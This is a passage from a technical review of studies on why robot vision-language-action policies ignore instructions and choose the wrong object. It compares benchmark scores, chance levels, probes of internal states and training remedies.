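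This result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim in *LangForce* that, when the image determines the instruction, a model cannot learn to use language beyond what the image supplies. Xie and Alanwar attribute the result to a working connection between language and movement that the base model already had. That connection fitted the demonstrations before the network had any need to learn the colour code. In Object, by contrast, the arrangement of objects may be a cue that the pretrained network can use from the start.

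Whether a policy follows an instruction therefore seems to depend on which cues are sufficient and which of them the network learns first. An evaluator can predict from the scene design where policies are likely to ignore instructions, but must still test each policy. A small square is also much less prominent than a whole table of objects, and Xie and Alanwar tried only one training recipe.

### Whether a default task counts as a goal

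It is less clear that a robot acting on an empty instruction has a goal, since it has no requested task to get wrong. Jang and colleagues argue that it should hold still, which is sensible for a machine near people, but nothing in the ordinary training data taught it to do so. It could be moving because it never learned to wait, rather than because training replaced the intended goal with an unintended one.

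Consistency across starting states would be evidence of a goal, but the results are mixed. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 trials, put it on the stove in 28, and did various other tasks in most of the rest. The GR00T checkpoints were less consistent. From the same starting state, two random seeds led to the same outcome only 47% to 65% of the time. That looks more like a set of habits with different probabilities than the pursuit of one outcome.

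All 200 states also came from one simulated kitchen, with the objects in slightly different positions. A robot that repeated a familiar movement with small visual corrections could produce the same record as one that pursued "bowl on plate". All the checkpoints had been trained on LIBERO demonstrations, so the results don't show how often the same models would act without a request before that training, or in a real kitchen.

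If a robot completes the old task despite a clear new request, that is stronger evidence of a goal failure, especially when the robot can do the new task once the old target is gone. Even then, its goal could be the old object or the place where that object used to stand. Moving the bowl and the plate well away from their usual positions would help distinguish these explanations. If the robot still brought the two together, it would be pursuing that outcome, but if it reached for the empty spot, it would be repeating a movement.

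## Studies that score the choice of object separately from the skill of handling it

When researchers gave robots new instructions in familiar scenes, the robots often handled objects well but chose the wrong ones. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the Fang who led the work on LIBERO-CF) reported nearly the opposite. Its benchmark, INT-ACT, scores whether the robot approaches the right object separately from whether it completes the task. Most of the VLAs tested approached the right object but then failed to grasp it or put it in the right place, which points to capability failure.

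### The right object, handled badly

INT-ACT has 50 simulated tasks, most like "put the carrot on the plate". It builds on SimplerEnv, a simulator meant to give policies the scores they would get on a real robot. The tasks suit policies trained on BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Some tasks use objects that never appear in BridgeV2, some reword the instruction, and some add irrelevant objects to the table. Each policy attempted each task 72 times.

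Fang and colleagues recorded three scores. A trial counts as correct intention if the gripper ever comes within 5 cm of the object it is supposed to move, as a correct grasp if the gripper ever takes hold of that object, and as a success if the robot completes the task. The table gives some of the results for π0 after further training on BridgeV2.

| Test | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Success |
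|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimplerEnv tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Unfamiliar object to move | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| Unfamiliar destination | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Reworded verb | 88.9% | 63.9% | 38.5% |
| Extra objects on the table | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Object described by a clue | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Clue and extra objects together | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

Fang and colleagues describe intention as near-perfect, at 80% to 100%, for most of the VLAs in every category. This is roughly right for two versions of π0 and a model called Magma, except that their intention scores were 72% to 80% on instructions with a negation and 39% to 56% when a clue was combined with extra objects. A fourth model, SpatialVLA, approached the right object in only 18% of trials when both the object and the destination were unfamiliar. Averaged over all the tests, the four models had intention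 scores between 69.6% and 89.5% and success rates between 21.5% and 48.9%.

Fang and colleagues call this difference an "intention-action gap" and emphasise that it persists under distribution shift. But for π0 the gap was already 51 percentage points on the original tasks, compared with 54 on average, so the policy was unreliable at grasping and placing even without a shift.

Other results also suggest that skill was the problem in these scenes. π0 grasped an unfamiliar Coke can in 90% of trials but a familiar carrot in only 61%, so the object's shape probably mattered more than whether π0 had trained on it. A version of π0 trained on paraphrased instructions approached the right object in 98.6% of trials whether or not the verb was reworded, but rewording it lowered the success rate from 56.6% to 45.1%.

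A high intention score is weak evidence of choice when there is nothing else to pick up. The original scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination, so a robot that ignored the instruction and reached for the loose object would score close to 100%. In these scenes the score mainly measures whether the robot can find an object and reach it. Octo, an older type of policy, did so in only 57% or 75% of trials, depending on the size of the network.

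When the scene included a competing object, the results looked much more like goal failure. With only a carton of orange juice and a plate on the table, π0 approached the carton in 88% of trials and completed the task in 31%. In a version with a competing object and a negation in the instruction, it approached the carton in 3% of trials, moved a wrong object in 78% and never succeeded. SpatialVLA moved a wrong object in 63% of trials in that version. This task accounts for most of π0's low intention score on negations, because the model approached the right object in at least 85% of trials on each of the other three negation tasks.

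The researchers showed some of the altered scenes to PaliGemma, the vision-language network π0 is built on. PaliGemma could often identify the object a clue referred to, such as the carrot in an instruction about a rabbit's favourite vegetable. This suggests that training on robot data weakened an ability π0's base network had, but the researchers tried only a few examples.

### Five objects in changing places

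In every ordinary trial in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) placed an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker on a simulated table and told the robot to grasp one of them. Training included requests for different objects, so a policy could not do well by always taking the same one.

The experiment used four levels of variation in where the objects started each trial. At the lowest level, each object started within its own 4 by 6 cm patch, which is close to LIBERO's arrangement. The next two levels enlarged the patches to 8 by 12 cm and 12 by 16 cm. At the highest level, any object could start anywhere in a 35 by 50 cm area. Each policy was trained and tested at the same level.

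A further test used the smallest patches but changed which object stood where. Each object appeared in three of the five patches during training and in the other two during the test, so the policy had practised with every object and in every patch, but not with those combinations.

Each trial had three scores:

- **Success:** the robot was holding the requested object at the end.
- **Grasp-anything:** it grasped at least one object, requested or not, at some point.
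- **Reach:** its gripper finished within 5 cm of the requested object.

| Policy | Placement | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Small patches | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Medium patches | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | Large patches | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | Small patches, familiar pairings | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Small patches, unseen pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |
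| π0.5 | Large patches | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Anywhere | 6% | 15% | 16% |

On the unseen pairings, SmolVLA grasped something in 31% of trials but never ended up with the requested object. It finished near that object in only 2% of trials, compared with about 20% expected for a robot that picked one of the five patches at random. This gap suggests that the instruction still influenced the robot, sending it to places where the requested object had stood in training.

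The grasp-anything score also fell, from 57% to 31%. Choosing the wrong object may have caused some of that drop, because a robot that prepares to grasp a marker but reaches a mug instead may well miss. The score can't separate such misses from a general loss of skill.

With large patches, SmolVLA's failures resembled those in INT-ACT. It finished next to the requested object in all 100 trials but was holding it in only 41. So the same kind of policy mainly showed capability failures when the patches grew, but went to the wrong place when familiar pairings changed.

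When the objects could be anywhere, the robots seem to have failed both at choosing the right object and at handling it. Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures in scenes with several objects to target selection, partly because SmolVLA's success rose to 15% when they left just one object on the table. But SmolVLA still failed in 85% of those single-object trials, so it also lacked handling skill.

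Adding a second object reduced the share of trials in which the robot grasped anything at all from 24% to 4%. Choosing the wrong object would not explain this drop by itself, because a robot that grasped as well as before would still have picked up something in about 24% of trials.

Emukpere and colleagues watched the failures and saw that the robot usually made a smooth, confident grasp at a seemingly arbitrary spot, sometimes catching an object by accident. This may be why the grasp-anything score rose again to 12% with five objects on the table. The score therefore depends partly on how crowded the table is, and a low score can result from either poor grasping or a good grasping movement where there is no object.

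When objects could be anywhere, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left SmolVLA's success rate at 1% to 2% and raised π0.5's only from 4% to 6%.

### What robots moved when they failed

ManipScope, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, contains stronger evidence of wrong choices. In eleven of its 48 scenes, the robot has to pick up one of several candidates, such as the red block, the cup on the tray or the mug next to the bowl. Twelve policies each attempted every one of these scenes 100 times and failed in 9,587 of the 13,200 trials.

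The simulator logged how far the objects moved, so Li and colleagues could sort the failures by what the robot had displaced by at least 5 cm:

| What moved | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Only a wrong object | 38.4% |
| A wrong object and the requested one | 46.1% |
| Only the requested object | 3.0% |
| Nothing | 12.4% |

Robots displaced a wrong object in 84.6% of failures. Some of these could be capability failures, since a clumsy robot might knock a neighbouring block on its way to the right one. When both the wrong and the right object moved, the log did not show which moved first.

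To check whether accidental bumps had displaced the objects, Li and colleagues ran another 2,400 trials with ten of the policies and recorded the grippers' contacts. They counted a grasp only if both fingers of one gripper touched the object for several consecutive measurements, the gripper was partly closed, and the object moved at least 2 cm with it. The robots grasped a wrong object in 83% of 1,655 failures but in only 5.8% of 745 successes, so accidental bumps don't explain most of the displacements.

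The mix of failures varied between scenes. Wrong objects were involved in 32% of the failures in the scene that asked for the smaller block, compared with 94% in the scene that asked for the block on the plate. Success was also below 10% when the policies had to pick up the block behind a can. However, the robot moved nothing in 60% of those failures, so difficulty reaching the block may have been a larger problem.

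Capability failures were also common in a smaller experiment, where five policies and two language-model agents failed 105 times on six tasks that involved picking up an object. They moved a wrong object first in 51 of the failures, the right object first in 39, and no candidate object in 15. The 84.6% figure therefore describes one set of scenes and policies and isn't an estimate of how often robots in general choose wrongly.

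### Asking for every object in turn

To test whether the robots were guessing or had fixed preferences, Li and colleagues replayed the same starting state several times and asked for a different candidate object each time. They used ten scenes, with ten starting states in each. The first object the robot moved by at least 5 cm counted as its choice.

Their main score, which they call all-*k* correctness, is the share of starting states in which the robot follows every instruction:

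$$P_{\text{all-}k} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\prod_{j=1}^{k} c_{s,j}.$$

Here *S* is the number of starting states, *k* is the number of candidates, and $c_{s,j}$ is 1 if the robot chose candidate *j* when asked for it in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. One wrong choice makes the product zero for that state.

Averaging results across instructions can make a fixed preference look like guessing. In the scene with a small and a large block, ten policies chose the small block in 89 of the 100 trials that requested it, but chose the large block in only 8 of the 100 trials that requested that one. They followed 48.5% of the instructions overall, close to the 50% expected from chance. But they followed both instructions from only 3 of 100 starting states, because they usually took the small block whatever the request.

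To calculate the chance level, imagine a robot that ignores the instruction and picks one of the *k* candidates at random in each trial. It has a probability of 1/*k* of matching any one instruction. If its choices are independent, the probability of matching all *k* instructions is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\times\frac{1}{k}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{k}}_{k\text{ trials}} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}.$$

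This comes to 25% with two candidates, 3.7% with three and 0.4% with four. ManipScope used six scenes with two candidates, three with three and one with four, so the average chance level is

$$\frac{6(25\%)+3(3.7\%)+1(0.4\%)}{10}\approx 16\%.$$

The random robot can also pick the same object every time. The probability of this is $(1/k)^k$ for each of the $k$ objects, or $k^{1-k}$ in total, which averages 33% over the ten scenes.

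Li and colleagues compared ten policies with these chance levels and with GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model that controlled the arm through software tools. They ran GPT-6 Astra on half as many starting states per scene as the policies.

| Behaviour from one starting state | Ten policies | Random choice | GPT-6 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed every instruction | 3.9% | 16% | 88% |
| Moved the same object first every time | 68% | 33% | 2% |
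| Moved nothing in any trial | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Some other pattern | 23% | 50% | 10% |

Each case was one policy in one starting state. The policies followed every instruction in 39 of 1,000 cases, fewer than they would have by guessing, largely because they repeated the same choice about twice as often as chance would predict.

The average across scenes hides how well LingBot-VA did in the three-colour scene. The model followed every instruction in 17% of its states, about the average chance level, but ten of its 17 successes came from that scene, where the chance level is only 3.7%. Comparing the result in each scene with that scene's chance level avoids this problem.

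All-*k* correctness is also a strict measure for a robot that makes occasional mistakes. If a robot follows each request with an independent probability of 90%, it will follow both requests from 81% of states with two candidates and all four from 66% of states with four. The GPT-6 agent chose the requested object in 118 of 125 trials (94%), but followed every instruction from 44 of its 50 states (88%).

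### Why the requested object determined the success rate

The same preferences explain the earlier contrast between 77.0% success in the scene where the robot was asked for the smaller block and 1.2% in the scene where it was asked for the block on the plate.

When Li and colleagues varied the requests, ten of the policies chose the block beside the plate in 99 of the 100 trials that asked for it, but chose the block on the plate in only 2 of the 100 trials that asked for that one. If the ordinary test had asked for the other block in both scenes, the same policies, with the same training, would probably have done badly in the first scene and well in the second.

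This also makes comparing policies risky, because two policies with opposite preferences could swap ranks if the benchmark used a different target object.

### Controls for unfamiliar scenes and missing skills

The policies had not trained in the ManipScope scenes, so they might have chosen badly because the scenes were unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the policies new requests in unmodified training scenes.

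In one training task, the robot arranges three blocks by size, and every scripted demonstration starts with the smallest. Given the instruction "Pick up the largest block" instead, eight policies moved the largest block first in 1 of 160 trials and the smallest first in 145. They still completed the original arranging task in 112 trials.

The colour tasks gave a similar result. Li and colleagues tested six policies whose published success rates they had reproduced. When asked for the blue block, five of the policies moved the red block first in 99 of 100 trials and never moved the blue one first. The scripted demonstrations always began with the red block. The sixth policy, π0.5, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 trials.

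These are some of the clearest goal failures in the study, because the robots were in familiar surroundings and often completed an entire task that nobody had requested. An unfamiliar scene therefore cannot be the cause, but the requests were still new, since the training instructions had always described the whole arranging or stacking task. The cause of the preferences is also uncertain. Li and colleagues predicted the preference for the smallest block from the order of the demonstrations before they saw the results, but the smallest block may also be the easiest to grasp.

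A second control tested for missing skills. As described earlier, nearly all the policies could perform most of the training tasks linked to the new scenes. Li and colleagues also removed six combinations of policy and scene where success on a linked task was below 30%. The policies followed every instruction in only 29 of the remaining 940 cases (3.1%), so those weak skills did not explain the low average.

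The combined ManipScope results exclude two policies. π0 completed only 2 of 140 trials on the linked training tasks, so its failures were weak evidence of whether it followed instructions. Every ManipScope instruction was unfamiliar to X-VLA because it was trained on short task names rather than full sentences.

The GPT-6 agent served as a positive control, a system that should pass if the test is fair. Its score of 88% shows that the instructions made sense and the arm could reach the objects, but not that the policies had the necessary skill, because the agent controlled the arm differently, using position measurements and feedback after each movement. A control for skill has to use the policy itself, and none of these tests checked whether each policy could pick up each candidate from its exact position when no other candidate was present.

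Li and colleagues' experiment with DM0.5 comes closer to that check. In the three-colour scene, DM0.5 succeeded in 12 of 30 trials on its own and in 27 of 30 when the GPT-6 agent first moved the open gripper to the requested block. The agent therefore chose the block and made part of the movement, but DM0.5 still had to grasp and lift it.

Li and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction's influence on DM0.5 with a method similar to the one that had helped π0.5 on LIBERO-CF. At each of the three strengths they tried, DM0.5 still failed to follow the full set of colour instructions from any of ten starting states. The instruction may have had little useful influence on this policy to begin with.

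### Why the studies disagree

The three studies gave robots different choices, trained them on different data and used different definitions of a correct choice:

| Study | Objects the robot could choose | Training data | What counted as the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT-ACT | Usually one, with competing objects in some tests | BridgeV2 for most of the policies | Gripper within 5 cm at any moment |
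| Emukpere and colleagues | Five | New simulated demonstrations of grasping each object | Gripper within 5 cm at the end |
| ManipScope | Two to four in the replayed scenes | RoboTwin, where each block task had one fixed goal | First object displaced by at least 5 cm |

The definitions alone can make a large difference. In ManipScope's eleven scenes, the overall success rate was 27.4%, and the requested object also moved in 49.1% of the failures. If the gripper itself moved the object in those trials, it must have come close enough to satisfy INT-ACT's definition of correct intention. The intention score would then be at least

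$$27.4\% + 0.491 \times 72.6\% \approx 63\%.$$

In the ManipScope trials with gripper records, robots grasped a wrong object in most of their failures, although ManipScope's rates of 63% correct intention and 27% success would appear to show an intention-action gap too. A robot that picked up the wrong block and later touched the right one would count as having the correct intention under INT-ACT's rule, but as having chosen wrongly under ManipScope's.

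The choice of scenes also affects the score for choosing the right object. If only one loose object is on the table, any definition of a correct choice will favour a robot that can reach it. INT-ACT therefore provides good evidence of poor grasping and placing, but most of its tests could not have revealed a preference for another object. ManipScope selected scenes in which the robot needed the instruction to identify the target, so it had many more chances to choose wrongly.

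Training data affect which wrong choices a robot makes. Li and colleagues repeated their test in LIBERO's Object suite, where the requested object had stood in one of only two positions during training. When the newly requested object was in the other training position, π0.5 and StarVLA chose correctly in at least 99% of trials. When it stood anywhere else, π0.5 chose it in 49 of 400 trials and StarVLA in none. Both models usually went to the position that the requested object had occupied in its own training task.

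This behaviour resembles SmolVLA's on unseen pairings and is quite different from always choosing the red block. In RoboTwin's block tasks, the blocks started anywhere in a 56 by 13 cm area, so memorising a position would not have helped. But the demonstrations always handled the same block first, which gave the policies a different proxy to learn. The LIBERO and RoboTwin tests used separately trained policies, so the training data may not explain the whole difference between their results.

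The findings are compatible, because a policy can be poor at grasping and also choose the wrong object, as π0 did in different parts of INT-ACT. The studies can't provide a general percentage of robot failures due to choosing the wrong object, since that number would change with the scenes and the policies.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer test would run the same policies in scenes with at least two objects that they can handle about equally well. From each saved starting state, experimenters would request every object in turn. They would then swap the objects and repeat the requests, because a robot that has memorised positions can pass the first round of requests.

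The record should include the first object the robot grasps or moves, any objects it handles later, and every task it completes. LIBERO-CF's grounding score uses contact with the requested object, but contact can be accidental. In 21 successful trials of the smaller ManipScope experiment, the robot touched a wrong object first, and in 15 of those trials that object moved less than 5 cm. Automatic records of movement and grasping also contain errors, so someone should check a sample against video.

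To test skill, the evaluator could leave each candidate object alone on the table, in the same position, and ask the policy to pick it up. This would extend the control that Emukpere and colleagues used. Removing the other objects also makes the scene less cluttered, so a familiar training task would provide a second check. A separate system could confirm that the full set of requests is possible.

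With these records, the evaluator could divide success into choice and completion. If a trial can succeed only when the robot first chooses the right object, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right choice}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{right choice}).$$

Li and colleagues' results from a separate colour experiment show how useful this can be. Each policy had 80 trials, and its first firm contact with a block counted as its choice:

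| Policy | Chose the requested block | Succeeded after choosing it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69 of 80 | 63 of 69 | 79% |
| Motus | 32 of 80 | 32 of 32 | 40% |

Motus had the lower success rate but finished the task every time it chose the correct block, so more grasping practice would not have raised its score in these trials. Motus also predicts video of what will happen next. In all 77 cases where its first prediction was readable, the predicted target matched the block it later touched, and in 46 of them that was the wrong block. Because these errors were visible before the robot touched anything, an accidental slip of the arm is an unlikely explanation.

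The completion rate after a correct choice can still overstate a policy's handling skill, because the policy may choose correctly mainly when the object is easy to reach. Testing each object alone would help detect this.

The test also needs enough starting states. With two candidate objects, a robot that chooses at random has a 5.6% chance of never following both instructions from the same state across ten states, so a score of 0 out of 10 is only weak evidence that it isn't guessing. The chance that it would choose the same object under both instructions in all ten states is about 0.1%. An evaluator who records which object the robot chose can therefore identify a fixed preference from fewer trials than one who records only whether it followed the instructions.

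## What the robot is doing when it chooses wrongly

When someone asks for the plate and the robot neatly delivers the bowl, there are at least three possible explanations. The robot may be pursuing an outcome, namely the bowl on the cabinet. It may be repeating a routine that training tied to this scene or this instruction. Or it may have mistaken the bowl for the plate. A single trial looks the same in all three cases, but the explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter rearranges the table:

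| Change to the scene | If the robot pursues an outcome | If it repeats a routine | If it misperceives the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bowl moves far away and its old place stays empty | It goes to the bowl | It reaches for the empty place | It goes to whatever it takes for the plate |
| Another object takes the bowl's old place | It still goes to the bowl | It picks up the other object | It goes to whatever it takes for the plate |
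| The plate becomes easier to recognise | It still delivers the bowl | It still follows the routine | It makes fewer mistakes |

These are the pure cases, but a routine can also include visual corrections, so that the arm starts towards a familiar place and then steers onto whatever it finds there. Much of the evidence suggests something like this.

### Labelling what the policies did

Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 do much worse under counterfactual changes than under nuisance changes. To see what the policies were doing instead, they built 381 targeted trials. In some they changed the verb, object or destination in the instruction, and in others they kept the instruction and moved the objects. An annotator compared each recording with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the demonstrations.

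| What the policy did | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a familiar behaviour | 69% | 73% |
| Met the changed requirement, fully or nearly | 27% | 14% |
| Collapsed without a coherent movement | 4% | 13% |

Of π0.5's 264 familiar behaviours, 200 were the original task, 59 were another demonstrated task and 5 combined parts of different tasks. In one of those 5, the robot completed a segment of one task and then began a segment of another, although the instruction called for neither.

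A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the trials. The two annotators agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of these trials (κ = 0.78), but agreed in only 74% when using all seven of the study's detailed categories. For the Goal suite, the labels were also checked with a program that looked for the demonstration most similar to each movement. Its results matched the human label in 87 of 99 usable cases.

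The 69% figure depends on the mix of tests. In 90 of the trials, the familiar behaviour could still be correct, because the target had moved only 10 cm or the instruction described its location in new words. Without those trials, the share rises to 87%.

The instruction often affected the choice even when the policy chose wrongly. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, π0.5 switched to a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 trials and repeated the original in only 7. A policy that ignored language would have kept repeating the original. But other changes had little effect. π0.5 still did the original task in 27 of 33 trials with a new verb, and in all 30 trials with a new destination in the Spatial suite.

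### Moving the wrong object

Three tests in the Object suite kept the instruction the same and separated choosing an object from steering the arm. When the target moved 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 trials. When the target traded places with another object, π0.5 still went to the place it had originally chosen in 25 of 30 trials.

The third test combined the two changes. If the instruction asks for the soup, for example, the soup trades places with the milk, and the milk then moves 10 cm away from the soup's old place. In all nine trials, the arm went for the object swapped with the requested one (the milk, in this example) and tracked it smoothly to its new position.

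This result rules out the replay of fixed coordinates in these trials, because a robot doing that would have closed its gripper on the empty spot. It also rules out a proxy goal such as "put the soup in the basket", because the robot left the soup on the table. The remaining candidates are a routine with visual corrections and a goal defined by place, such as "put whatever is around here in the basket".

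Nine trials is a small sample, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of around 70%. The shift was also short. Zhang and colleagues, who identified the scene and instruction shortcuts in six VLAs, tested longer shifts. They moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle in LIBERO's Goal scene and left their old places empty. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the requested object.

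| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

The π models therefore correct for small displacements much better than for large ones, which is what a routine with local visual corrections would do. Zhang and colleagues also found that the part of π0.5 that produces movements relies less on the image of the object when the gripper is far away. The models may use vision to adjust the end of a reach but not to redirect the whole reach.

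The farthest objects were usually within reach. When Zhang and colleagues pushed π0.5's movements towards the object's true position and suppressed one influence of the instruction, the rate rose from 24% to 81%. But the policy completed the task in only 18% of those trials, so it also had trouble handling objects at that distance.

### Reading the wrong choice from the network

In π0.5, a vision-language network turns the image and the instruction into a large set of numbers, the policy's internal state, and a separate action network uses them to produce movements. Chen and colleagues examined this internal state in 45 Goal trials where π0.5 had switched to a different demonstrated task.

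For each trial, they computed the state that the altered instruction produced. They then gave the network the same image with each of the ten ordinary Goal instructions and ranked the ten resulting states by similarity to the altered instruction's state. The instruction for the task the robot had carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 trials, compared with the four or five expected by chance, and in the top three in 43.

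Similar wording explains part of this. Ranking the instructions by shared words, without using the network, put the executed task first in 22 cases. The internal state therefore contains information about the coming error that the wording doesn't. These switches are unlikely to be accidental slips of the arm, because the state that led to the movement already resembled the state for the wrong task.

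This kind of readout shows only that the state and the behaviour are correlated. Something else could still cause the choice, so Chen and colleagues tried changing the state.

The experiment used 50 pairs of Object tasks where the second task's object was also in the first task's scene. The robot began the first task, but at every decision its internal state was replaced with one computed from the second task's opening image and instruction. In 109 of 200 trials, the gripper ended up nearer the second task's object than the first's. This never happened in 200 control trials. The result was similar for GR00T-N1.7, at 121 of 200 trials.

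Neither policy completed the second task in any trial. They also never completed the first task, which had succeeded in all 200 control trials. The replacement state contained a frozen picture of a different scene, so the action network no longer had an up-to-date view of the table. That could explain why the robot never finished a task. Because the picture changed along with the instruction, the instruction may not have been what redirected the arm.

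A narrower test kept the image fixed and changed only the instruction used to produce the state, for a single decision. The resulting change in the predicted movement aligned more closely with the new task's demonstration than with those of other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.18 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment). This isolates the effect of language, but the robot did not carry out the movements.

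Together, the interventions show that the internal state influences where the arm goes, but not that the state contains a goal the rest of the network could pursue in a new scene. Li and colleagues likewise warn that an intervention can change a policy's actions without transferring the other instruction's goal.

### The requested name survives inside the policy

Jiang and colleagues asked whether policies choose the old object because they have lost track of the requested one. The policies usually chose the old object on a physical arm, as they did in simulation. Across six scenes, π0.5 picked up the old object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

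A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the policy's internal numbers, identified the requested object almost perfectly for both models, in simulated and real scenes. Complete loss of the object's name therefore can't explain the failure.

But the probe used the network's activations at the positions of the instruction's words, so it could succeed if the network only carried the word "milk" forward without connecting it to the carton on the table. High accuracy shows that the object's name is available, which is much weaker than showing that the policy represents where the object is.

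Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much different inputs contribute to the movements. These networks exchange information through attention, which sets how much each piece of input, such as a word or an image patch, draws from every other piece. By their estimate, the instruction contributed 26% to 28% in π0.5 on LIBERO, 9.7% on the physical arm and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. They say these patterns accompany the failure but do not claim to have found its cause.

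Language can have a large effect even when its direct share is small, because information from the instruction can also reach the movements through the image. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked the two routes separately in π0.5. When they stopped the action network from reading the text, success stayed between 96.5% and 99.0% on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites but fell to 39.0% on Long. When they instead stopped the image and text from exchanging information beforehand, success on Goal fell from 96.0% to 11.5%, about what π0.5 scores there with no instruction. Success stayed above 70% on Spatial and Object, where the scene can reveal the task.

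### Two influences of the same instruction

Shi and colleagues tested familiar scenes, where recalling an object's usual place and finding it in the image lead to the same reach. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test but moved the requested object, so that recall and vision would lead to different reaches.

They ran π0.5 in 200 trials per condition and counted how often the gripper first closed on the moved object. They excluded cases where the object had landed on another task's usual target position, since the robot might have gone there out of habit.

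| Change to π0.5 | First closed on the moved object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Image can't draw on the instruction | 0 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Action network can't read the instruction directly | 64 of 200 | 81 of 200 |

The route through the image helped the robot find the object, while the direct route drew it back to the usual place. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials.

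In another test, the image was still based on the original request for orange juice, but the direct route gave the action network an instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper first closed where that object had been during training. It never did so when the action network received the original instruction or none at all. This is strong evidence that the robot had learned to associate an instruction with a place.

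In the same tests, π0 also returned to the usual place, but blocking either route never made it reach the moved object. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the object's new position was 6.4 times the image average, but in π0 this attention did not follow the object. The two policies make nearly the same mistake, but π0.5 often locates the object and is overridden, while π0 seems not to have connected the name to the object at all. Of the three original explanations, misperception fits π0 better than π0.5.

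Zhang and colleagues found that attention in π0.5 usually favours the requested object, which partly conflicts with an example from Jiang and colleagues. When Jiang and colleagues changed a request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce. But BBQ sauce was also an exception in Zhang and colleagues' results. Attention from its name barely favoured the right bottle, and correcting the two routes did not help the robot reach it. The example may therefore be unrepresentative of π0.5's attention to other objects.

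The two studies also differ on where π0.5 goes when the request changes. Jiang and colleagues found that it usually headed for the scene's old target, while Zhang and colleagues found that it usually headed for where the requested object had been during training. In LIBERO's Object suite, those can be the same spot, because every task's target started in one of two positions. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes where the spots differed. In some of the trials that Jiang and colleagues attribute to the scene, π0.5 may therefore have been responding to the instruction, but this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies' figures.

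### Training the same instruction in different scenes

Earlier work had shown that a policy can often infer its task from the image alone. Chen and colleagues point out that the instruction alone can also be enough. If "pick up the soup" always came with nearly the same movement in training, a policy could learn either of two rules:

$$\text{grounded: } \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big), \qquad \text{lookup: } \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big).$$

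The grounded rule identifies the object the instruction ℓ refers to, $r(\ell)$, finds it in the scene *s* with the function *g*, and chooses the action *a*. The lookup rule finds the demonstrated instruction most similar to ℓ, written $k(\ell)$, and performs the movements demonstrated with it. Both rules fit the demonstrations, so training does little to favour the grounded rule.

Their remedy adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different action because the objects have moved. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded movement to match, then replayed the new movement and kept it if it succeeded. The full method also trains on each demonstration and its altered counterpart in the same update.

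With the same number of training steps and examples per step, average success with swapped positions on LIBERO-PRO rose from 36% to 59%. Success on new tasks rose less, from 21% to 28%. More demonstrations of the usual kind didn't have this effect. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the original data, success with swapped positions and success on new tasks both stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the ordinary tasks.

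The policy improved mainly at distinctions that the training data required it to make. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial suite, the policy still put the object in the original place in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the official π0.5. But when the instruction named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial demonstration involves the same black bowl, so the new data never required the policy to use the object's name.

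The changed scene also has to look different to the policy. In an early version for the Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, avoided the problem.

Another test of the method used a physical UR5e arm to put one of four objects in a box. Each policy learned from 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or divided among four layouts.

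| Test on the physical arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Objects and box in unseen positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Two cans trading places | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

The rise from 3 to 35 of 40 is large, but some of it may come from better reaching rather than better choice of object. The four-layout policies had also practised reaching to more parts of the table.

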